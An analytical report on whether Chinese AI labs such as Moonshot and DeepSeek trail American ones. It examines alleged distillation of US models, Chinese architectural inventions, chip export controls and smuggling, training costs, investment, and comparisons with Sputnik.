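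Xia's dates are too favourable to Moonshot, because the public first got Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before K3. But even five weeks would be very short for training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the beginning. It would be enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stage of training. Xia's reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks K3 is a copy of Fable, and a poor answer to the claim that Moonshot used Fable to improve it.

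In the September advisory, the agencies go further than Anthropic had. They say the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. They also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

Some of the advisory's details are wrong or badly explained. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At most three of them existed when R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, which could account for some of the others, but GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period ended. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone use. The agencies also mention that MiniMax's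 staff used Claude Code to write software, which may have broken Anthropic's rules but is not distillation. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory to identify which American models were used to train which Chinese ones.

The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this wording is cautious and does not say that Beijing directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. According to Osmonbekov (2026), *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The ministry did not address any particular account or request.

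The first step of the argument is probably true of several Chinese companies, because Anthropic's account is specific, the agencies' account broadly matches it, and any company that could get useful training data so cheaply would have an obvious reason to.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. That doesn't follow, because a company may distill heavily if it is cheap, even if it helps only a little. To measure how much distillation contributes, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could run such a test, and none has published one.

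Judging by rough arithmetic, distillation could matter much more in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, than in pretraining. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the company collected about 7 billion tokens. It trained Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, on 15.5 trillion, over 2,000 times as many, so Claude's answers could have made up only a tiny part of pretraining. Post-training uses far less data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to change its small models completely, and Moonshot had more than four times as many exchanges with Claude. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3 was further behind in pretraining than overall is consistent with this.

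The length of the lag also counts against the view that distillation explains nearly all Chinese progress. MiniMax took a day to start collecting answers from a new Claude model. If Chinese companies lacked only good answers, they should be able to match an American model within weeks of its release, but they usually take months. They must also lack something else, most likely the computing power to build a base model as strong as the American model's.

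DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case of a Chinese model learning without a teacher. Nature published DeepSeek's paper on it in September 2025, after peer review. The researchers started with V3 and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. They showed it no worked solutions. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and the training method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scored each attempt against the others:

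score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives each correct attempt a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An experimental version called R1-Zero, trained by this method alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on competition mathematics.

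DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had written. It also conceded that V3's training data came from the web and included many pages of answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The reviewers could judge the method but not inspect all of DeepSeek's training data. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Nature that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested the method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek did not need answers from American models to teach a model to reason. It has little bearing on K3, which a different company built 18 months later.

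Those who think distillation explains K3 point to its weakness at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the reasoning that Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so training data made from Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. A model trained on that data would be good at programming and poor at hacking, as K3 was. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their filters off, which revealed skills that distillation could hardly have copied.

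Other explanations predict the same result. Chinese models trail on most long tasks, including ones that no filter blocks, and a break-in is a long task. DeepSeek's V3.1 was already more than 30 points behind on a hacking test in September 2025, long before Fable existed. Moonshot may also have spent little effort on hacking, which it left out of its published benchmarks. A better test would use another subject that the filters block. Fable refuses most of the questions in GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, so a model trained on Fable's answers should do badly at it. But in results that Andrew Ho published, K3 did better than Opus and GPT-5.5. Moonshot could have trained K3 on biology answers from a less restrictive model, but the result still weakens the argument.

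Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, draws the opposite conclusion from K3. He told The Information that the Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models". Arena's rankings only weakly support this view, because its voters judge how a single answer or web page looks, and a model can learn to produce good-looking work from another model's examples more easily than it can learn to carry out a long task. But K3 beat Fable 5 in the vote on front-end code, which a mere imitation should not do.

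The second step is therefore unproven, and probably false if "most" means more than half. Distillation seems to have helped several Chinese companies with post-training, perhaps speeding it up by months. But it can't explain their base models, and the companies also have methods of their own.

### Two Chinese inventions

DeepSeek introduced its best-known invention, multi-head latent attention, with its V2 model in May 2024. It reduces the memory needed for attention, the part of a transformer that lets the model take account of earlier text. For each token it reads, the model computes two lists of numbers: a key, which helps determine whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information to use if it is. The model keeps both in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. With a long document, they can take up more memory than the chips have free, so fewer customers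 can use the model at once.

V2 has 128 attention heads, which look for different kinds of connection in the text. In the standard design each head would need 128 numbers for a token's key and another 128 for its value, or 32,768 numbers in each layer of the network. DeepSeek trained the model to squeeze this information into one short list and to recover the keys and values from it:

c = W₁h, key = W₂c, value = W₃c

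The list h is the layer's current description of the token, and the W's are tables of weights that the model learns in training. The model keeps in memory only c, which has 512 numbers, and another 64 numbers that record the token's position, for a total of 576 instead of 32,768. DeepSeek reported slightly better results than with standard attention, although compression of this kind could make a model worse. V2 needed 93.3% less of this memory than DeepSeek's previous large model, which already used a form of attention that needs less memory than the standard one.

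Later Chinese designs also required less calculation. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had reduced the complexity of attention "by an order of magnitude" by concentrating on the most relevant tokens. He thinks they did so because they had less compute, while American laboratories at first had enough to use an inefficient technique.

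Moonshot published its Attention Residuals in March 2026. They modify the residual networks that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory invented in 2015. A language model passes text through dozens of layers, and in a residual network each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads:

input = v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

Every earlier output v has the same weight in this sum. By the fiftieth layer, something useful from the third is one item among fifty, and the later layers can drown it out. Moonshot replaced the plain sum with a weighted one:

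input = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The weights a are positive and add up to 1. The model computes them separately for each token, much as ordinary attention weights words, so a layer can draw mainly on the third layer for one token and on the fortieth for another. Moonshot reported that a model with this change needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one. That is a useful reduction for one design change, but it is small beside the 33-fold difference in training compute between Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. Chinese companies would need many such inventions to make up for their shortage of chips.

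Developers outside China have adopted some Chinese methods. The French company Mistral used DeepSeek's design, including the compressed memory, for Mistral Large 3. The American chipmaker Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle have trained reasoning models with GRPO or variants of it. DeepSeek developed GRPO by simplifying a method that OpenAI published in 2017, so American researchers have adopted a Chinese improvement to an American method.

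### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

A company can distill from several teachers with different strengths and keep only their good answers. The third step of the argument assumes that a distiller can only imitate one teacher, which would generally leave it a little worse than that teacher. If a teacher solves each problem in a set half the time, a distiller that asks four times and keeps only correct answers will have a solution to about 94% of the problems, so its training data will be much better than the teacher's typical work. Selecting answers this way works only where someone can check them, as in mathematics and programming.

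A student model can also keep learning without its teacher. In 2025, Nvidia trained one of its Llama-Nemotron models, built from Meta's Llama, on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It then trained the model further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Nvidia's model scored 76% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and R1 scored 71.5%.

A distilled model can therefore pass its teacher. Passing the whole frontier is harder, and no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index. Distillation is less useful to a company in front, because it has no better model to learn from, and a follower has to wait until the leader makes its model available to query. A Chinese company that relied mainly on distillation would probably stay behind for as long as American companies kept improving. This conclusion applies only to companies for which distillation is the main source of progress.

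### American use of Chinese models

American companies also build on other people's work, and in several cases on Chinese models:

| Who | What they used | Permission | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi model, as a basis for its own | Moonshot published the weights for others to use | Anysphere acknowledged it |
| Thinking Machines | Kimi K2.5's outputs | Moonshot published the weights for others to use | Press report |
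| Nvidia | R1's outputs | DeepSeek's licence allows distillation | Nvidia's own paper |
| MiniMax | Claude's outputs | Anthropic forbids it | Anthropic's account |
| Moonshot | Fable 5's outputs, allegedly | Anthropic forbids it | Statements by American officials |
| Anthropic | Books from pirate libraries, allegedly | The authors had not agreed | Lawsuit and settlement |

Fortune (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up, distilled a Chinese model in the strict sense when it used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, which it released the day before K3.

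The two cases differ in consent, since Moonshot and DeepSeek invited others to use their models, while Anthropic refused and the Chinese companies allegedly lied to get access. That difference matters morally and perhaps legally, but it does not change what distillation shows about a company's ability. If learning from Claude shows that Moonshot cannot do real research, learning from Kimi should show the same about Thinking Machines, but hardly anyone draws that conclusion. People who apply the argument only to Chinese companies are probably filling a gap in the evidence with the leadership assumption.

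The comparison with books is about permission. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 works it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that other American AI companies face similar suits from artists, authors and the media. In both distillation and the use of books, a company trained a commercial product on material that its owners had not offered.

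Distilling a model is only partly like training on books. The judge in Anthropic's case ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use and that the problem was the pirated copies. Authors own the copyright in their books, but American law generally gives no copyright in machine-written text with no human author, so Anthropic's complaint about distillation rests more on broken contracts and fake accounts than on copyright. A distilled model also competes directly with the model it learned from, while a chatbot is at most a partial substitute for a novel. Even so, an American company that defends training on other people's writing without permission is in an awkward position when it objects to a rival training on its model's output.

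### What counts as real progress

The last step of the argument fails because the origin of an ability doesn't determine whether it exists. A programmer who uses K3 gets the same help however the model acquired its abilities. Ameya Kanitkar, of the measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that of the engineering tasks the company tracks, Chinese models handle about 75% "reasonably well". Dangerous abilities are also real whatever their origin. According to The Decoder, K3 helped testers from UK AISI and CAISI develop attacks without refusing.

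Distillation is a good reason to look more closely at test results. A student model may learn to imitate its teacher's answers to common kinds of question without handling unusual ones as well, and its scores on public benchmarks would then overstate its ability. Held-out tests correct for this, and Chinese models lag further behind on them than on public benchmarks. However, efforts to score well on public tests would produce the same gap.

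The origin of an ability matters most for forecasting. If American companies stop others from training on their models' answers, only companies that depend on this practice, known as distillation, will slow down, not those that mainly use their own methods. American companies are now trying to stop it. The three agencies advise them to give suspected distillers subtly altered replies. The Next Web criticises this measure because innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it. If the defences work and distillation is the core of Chinese development, the lag should grow noticeably in 2027, and by more at companies such as MiniMax that allegedly relied on it heavily. Tighter chip controls would also lengthen the lag, so comparing companies will reveal more about the role of distillation than the national average will.

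## Chips, money and cheap models

The effect of tighter chip controls on Chinese developers depends on how much chips matter, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about that from the same models. A week before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". After the release, The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported an objection from Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who argued that export controls and huge American data centres rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

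The pessimistic argument about China holds that its lag must persist or grow, because a model's capability depends on the compute behind it and export controls limit China's compute. The opposite argument is that chips and capital hardly matter, because Chinese models are cheap. K3 fits neither argument well, because a start-up with about 300 employees built a model that came close to the frontier but did not reach it.

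### How much compute China has

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
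| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the range is so wide that China could have between 9% and 24% of the world's roughly 20 million.

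China has 1.8 million of the chips within its borders, or 9% of the total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar share. It puts 10% of the compute installed since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. The American advantage is about seven to one when measured by where the compute is located, but smaller when measured by who uses it, because Chinese companies rent over a third of their compute abroad.

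### What the controls restrict

The rules of October 2022 banned the sale to China of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which matched the H100 in arithmetic but had slower connections. The United States banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's best chip at the time but very fast memory. The speed of running a model depends heavily on how quickly a chip can fetch the model's weights, so ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then limited imports, so part of the later shortage was China's own choice.

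The rules loosened and then tightened in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of each chip to China at half of what its maker sells for use in the United States. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe guidance issued on 31 May that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences.

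In November the department restricted renting chips in third countries. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. It cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that chips rented abroad could supply about a third of China's compute by the end of 2027. If Washington enforces the new rule, China will lose the largest single source of compute in ChinaTalk's table.

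### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to their stated buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Most of the range's width comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling is detected, which Epoch put at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

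Two cases make up most of the known total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, although nobody has proved it. Trade records also suggest large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

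Smuggling on this scale means the controls leak badly, but they can still have an effect. Epoch thinks smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price, and buyers can't ask Nvidia to repair them.

### Huawei's phone and its AI chips

The October 2022 rules aimed to keep Chinese factories from making advanced processors at 14 nanometres or below. A smaller number means a newer process that packs in more transistors. When Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone went on sale in August 2023, the Canadian firm TechInsights took it apart and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. People who had expected the rules to hold SMIC at 14 nanometres were wrong within a year. They had had a warning in 2022, when TechInsights found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip.

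It was also premature to take the phone as proof that the controls had failed, as others did. Apple was selling a phone with a 3-nanometre processor by that September. Three years later, according to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production still belongs to the 7-nanometre generation. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new chips.

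A phone processor was also a poor guide to AI chips, which are much larger. If defects fall at random on a sheet of silicon, the share of working chips is roughly:

share = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With an illustrative value of 0.3 for D, 74% of phone-sized chips of 1 square centimetre would work, but only 14% of chips of 6.65 square centimetres. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon, each of that larger size. In the next model, the Ascend 950, the pieces are about 4 square centimetres each, and 30% would work at the same defect rate. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them to waste less silicon, because TSMC had reportedly made many of the older pieces and Huawei now depends on SMIC.

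Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, which Hudson Institute cites, expects Huawei's output to be only 1 to 2% of American production.

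Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind instead, and many others depend on stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, promises China will be more than 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because China could make most of the chips it uses and still have far fewer than the US.

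Huawei's chips are more useful for running AI models than for training them. In remarks leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) find that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimate that in training, one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on Chinese chips, but it needed more than 50,000 of them, and the model performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

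### What Chinese companies say limits them

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the rule on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data centres abroad, and expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Executives have little reason to invent a shortage, because bad news can lower a company's share price, though they may like to blame Washington for delays with other causes. MiniMax and Moonshot have also complained of a shortage.

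Chan told a congressional committee that a lack of money, as well as export controls, restricts Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without export controls, the Chinese companies could not afford as many chips as the two American ones.

### From fewer chips to months of lag

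Both premises of the pessimistic argument are broadly true, but a growing lag doesn't follow from them. Let r be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and g the factor by which the frontier's compute grows in a year, counting better methods as extra compute. If capability depended on nothing else:

lag in months = 12 × log r / log g

With r = 7 and g = 10, a round number for illustration, the lag is about 10 months. It stays constant as long as r does, and grows only if China falls further behind in compute, which could happen. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China's shortage will worsen, and Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If the two countries' total compute reached that ratio, the formula would give a lag of 17 months.

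Since early 2025 Chinese models have mostly trailed US models by four to eight months, a smaller gap than the formula gives, so something has made up for part of the shortage. Distillation and efficient methods are the obvious candidates. National totals are also a loose guide to how much compute one company uses for one model. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put K3's pretraining at roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for LongCat. That is about a twentieth of Luong's figure for Grok 4, which is a year older and scores well below K3 on Epoch's index.

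With 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a company could in theory do K3's pretraining in about five days. But the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a project needs, because developers also test designs and train smaller trial versions. After the release, they need more compute to serve customers. A company short of chips may therefore be able to train one very good model but run fewer experiments than its rivals and have to turn customers away.

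### What the $5.6 million covered

The best-known evidence that chips and capital hardly matter comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek estimated that renting H800 chips for this final run, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would have cost $5.576 million.

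The number is believable for what it covers. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, this is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That speed is unremarkable, at around a sixth of the H800's theoretical maximum for the low-precision arithmetic that V3 mainly used.

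DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered chip rental for V3's final training run. DeepSeek wrote that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. But in January 2025, when R1 made the company famous and American technology shares fell, many commentators treated the figure as the price of R1, or of DeepSeek's whole effort, and compared it with American companies' annual budgets. If V3's final run used a fifth of the project's compute, the whole project's compute would have cost $28 million at the same rental rate.

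In September 2026, Osmonbekov reports, the American security agencies raised another objection, that distillation let DeepSeek understate its costs. Distillation, or learning from a rival's model, does save a company money on research. But the final training run took the same number of chip-hours wherever the training text came from, so this is another cost that the figure leaves out, not evidence that DeepSeek miscalculated.

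### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

Developers charge by the token, so buyers often compare list prices. The bill for a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. In a task with many steps, the model reads the whole record of its work again at each step, and developers charge less for this repeated text, known as cached input. CAISI used these prices per million tokens to compare DeepSeek's V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini:

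| Type of token | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Neither model is cheaper in every column, so the cheaper one depends on the job. Three invented examples show how much the result can change:

| Task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Read 100,000 new tokens once and write 20,000 | 24.4 cents | 16.5 cents |
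| Read 20,000 new and 1 million cached tokens and write 20,000 | 11.9 cents | 18.0 cents |
| The same, but V4 Pro writes 40,000 | 18.9 cents | 18.0 cents |

V4 Pro is 48% more expensive in the first example and 34% cheaper in the second. In the third, it loses its price advantage because it writes twice as much. CAISI found a similar spread in practice across seven benchmarks, where V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

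CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which holds the tasks constant but leaves out the cost of failures. If an attempt costs $1 and a model succeeds half the time, each success costs $2 on average, plus the cost of checking which attempts failed.

Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates the average cost of a task on its index. These were the figures for several models in July 2026:

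| Model | Country | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | 54 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | 51 | $0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | US | 51 | $0.26 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 cost nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Moonshot had raised its output price to $15 per million tokens, from $4 for Kimi K2.6. K3 also used more output tokens. Parasail's *Kimi K3 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes later measurements by Artificial Analysis in which K3 averaged 48,000 output tokens and $2.00 per task, compared with 29,000 and $1.99 for Sol. At $15 per million, K3's output tokens cost 72 cents per task, so most of the $2.00 was for input tokens.

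Both models ran at maximum effort in that comparison. At their lowest effort settings, Sol cost $0.26 a task and K3 cost $1.15, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. DeepSeek's models therefore fit the description of Chinese models as cheap, but K3 mostly does not.

### Twenty-three times the money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI's figures on the website *US vs China*. The Next Web compared this 23-fold difference with the 2.7% gap on Arena, a weak comparison that makes the American money look almost wasted. The 2.7% comes from a scale with an arbitrary zero, and private investment is only part of what either country spends.

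The investment figures cover money that outside investors put into private companies, not what companies spend from their own income. DeepSeek relied on its parent hedge fund until its first fundraising round for institutional investors in July 2026, so the best-known Chinese developer probably contributed nothing to the $12.4 billion. The figures also exclude Alibaba's capital spending, which was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and state money, such as the fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) that China's government set up in 2024 to invest in the chip industry over several years.

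American companies' own spending is also missing, and is larger than the private investment. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. Chan gives $650 billion for just four of them, an average of more than $160 billion each. If Alibaba kept up its third-quarter rate for a year, it would spend about $30 billion, roughly a fifth of that average. The difference between individual companies is much smaller than 23 to one, but the United States has more companies that can spend on this scale.

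### When the leader adopts the same methods

If a Chinese company finds a way to halve the compute needed for a given result, it gains as much as if it had doubled its chips. But once an American company with seven times the compute adopts the same method, its advantage is sevenfold again. Chinese developers publish more of their methods than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so American companies can copy Chinese methods more easily than Chinese companies can copy theirs.

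American prices have also fallen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that new American models had made performance near the frontier two to three times cheaper in eight days. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.1 undercut GLM-5.2, which had been the cheapest model at its level a week earlier. China regained the price advantage at the end of the month, when DeepSeek released a new V4-Flash. The programmer Simon Willison notes that it scored 50 on the index for about 3 cents a task, a tenth of the cost of similar models.

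Efficiency therefore does little to close the gap permanently, but it makes a lead less valuable to many customers. Osmonbekov reports that Chinese models cost a fifth as much as American ones on the three-quarters of engineering tasks that Larridin found they could handle. Buyers with such tasks have little reason to pay for the most advanced models, though a company that needs the hardest quarter done still has reason to.

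Chips remain necessary even as models become more efficient. When each task becomes cheaper, people tend to run many more of them, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. According to The Decoder, sceptics predicted a surplus of compute after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, but demand rose instead as reasoning models became popular. Companies with spare chips can profit from such a rise, while Moonshot had to turn new subscribers away.

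## How three Chinese releases were received

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment". Commentators used the phrase again for Kimi K3, as in ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). The phrase refers to the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, and usually means that a rival has suddenly shown the United States to be behind. But a strong reaction can come from either the rival's achievement or people's low expectations of it.

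### October 1957

Sputnik was a metal ball slightly larger than a basketball that circled the Earth every 100 minutes and sent out a radio beep. American officials had expected it. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* traces the CIA's warnings to President Eisenhower. In December 1955 the agency estimated that the Soviet Union could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so before the end of the year.

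The United States might have launched the first satellite. In 1955 the government chose a navy project with better scientific instruments over an army project that used an existing rocket, even though the navy project would take a year longer. CIA officials argued that launching first would bring great prestige. Eisenhower thought it would matter little, and he told reporters five days after Sputnik's launch that it did not worry him "one iota".

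Others were more worried, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a bomb across an ocean. Senator Richard Russell said Americans now knew "beyond a doubt" that the Soviets had such a missile, and NASA's history confirms that the United States could not yet match the feat. But politicians later claimed that the Soviets had also deployed more missiles than the United States. *Bad Idea*, a CSIS commentary on the misuse of the Sputnik comparison, calls this "missile gap" a myth.

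Polls from the time do not suggest that the whole country panicked. *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), International Affairs Seminars of Washington's record of a meeting held a year later, gives several. In one, 13% of Americans thought their country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. American Heritage reports a more alarming Gallup result, that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles. The two polls roughly agree, since 49% of Americans in the first thought their country was behind, but most of them expected it to catch up.

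Donald Michael, a social psychologist, told the 1958 meeting that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where leaders mistook the newspapers' excitement for the public's. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) may contain the same mistake. This informal analysis found near-hysteria in the United States less than two weeks after the launch.

### Comparing a model with a satellite

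The comparison between Sputnik and AI holds in at least two ways. In 1957 the US government kept secret much of what it knew about both countries' rockets, so the public judged the contest by the one launch it could see. American AI companies also have unreleased models that the public cannot use for comparison, such as Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The makers were also surprised by their success. Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, did not lead with Sputnik until its editors saw the American reaction. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because K3 had received "far more love than we expected", it wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Post (2026).

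Sputnik was the first satellite, while R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview and K3 five weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5. A Chinese model would be more like Sputnik if it could do something important that no American model could. Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* suggests that the real Sputnik moment came in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat a human champion at the board game Go. The win made China's government and technology companies realise that they were behind.

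Mistakes about AI models are also easier to correct. Anyone with an internet connection could try R1 within minutes, whereas only governments could find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The missile gap was still an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek had shown what it could do a month before it released R1. In December 2024 it published V3, the model from which it built R1, along with a technical report containing the $5.6 million figure that later became famous. Few people outside the field noticed.

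DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and claimed that it performed about as well as o1. According to Engelsberg Ideas, R1 beat o1 on two mathematics tests and a software test and cost 27 times less per token, but there were signs that it did worse in private tests of real-world tasks.

American stock markets then traded for four days without much alarm. On the fifth, 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. By then far more people had heard of DeepSeek because its free phone app had become very popular, though neither the model nor its published results had changed during the week.

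Mowshowitz thinks the app made R1 look better than it was. The app was free, came from an unknown company, and showed users the model's reasoning, which was new to them because OpenAI hid its models' reasoning. R1 also came out just before several new American models. He writes that within two weeks it was very clear that American companies were still ahead. Towfighi and Isidore recall in *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop 1% after China’s latest AI breakthrough* that American shares also recovered quickly.

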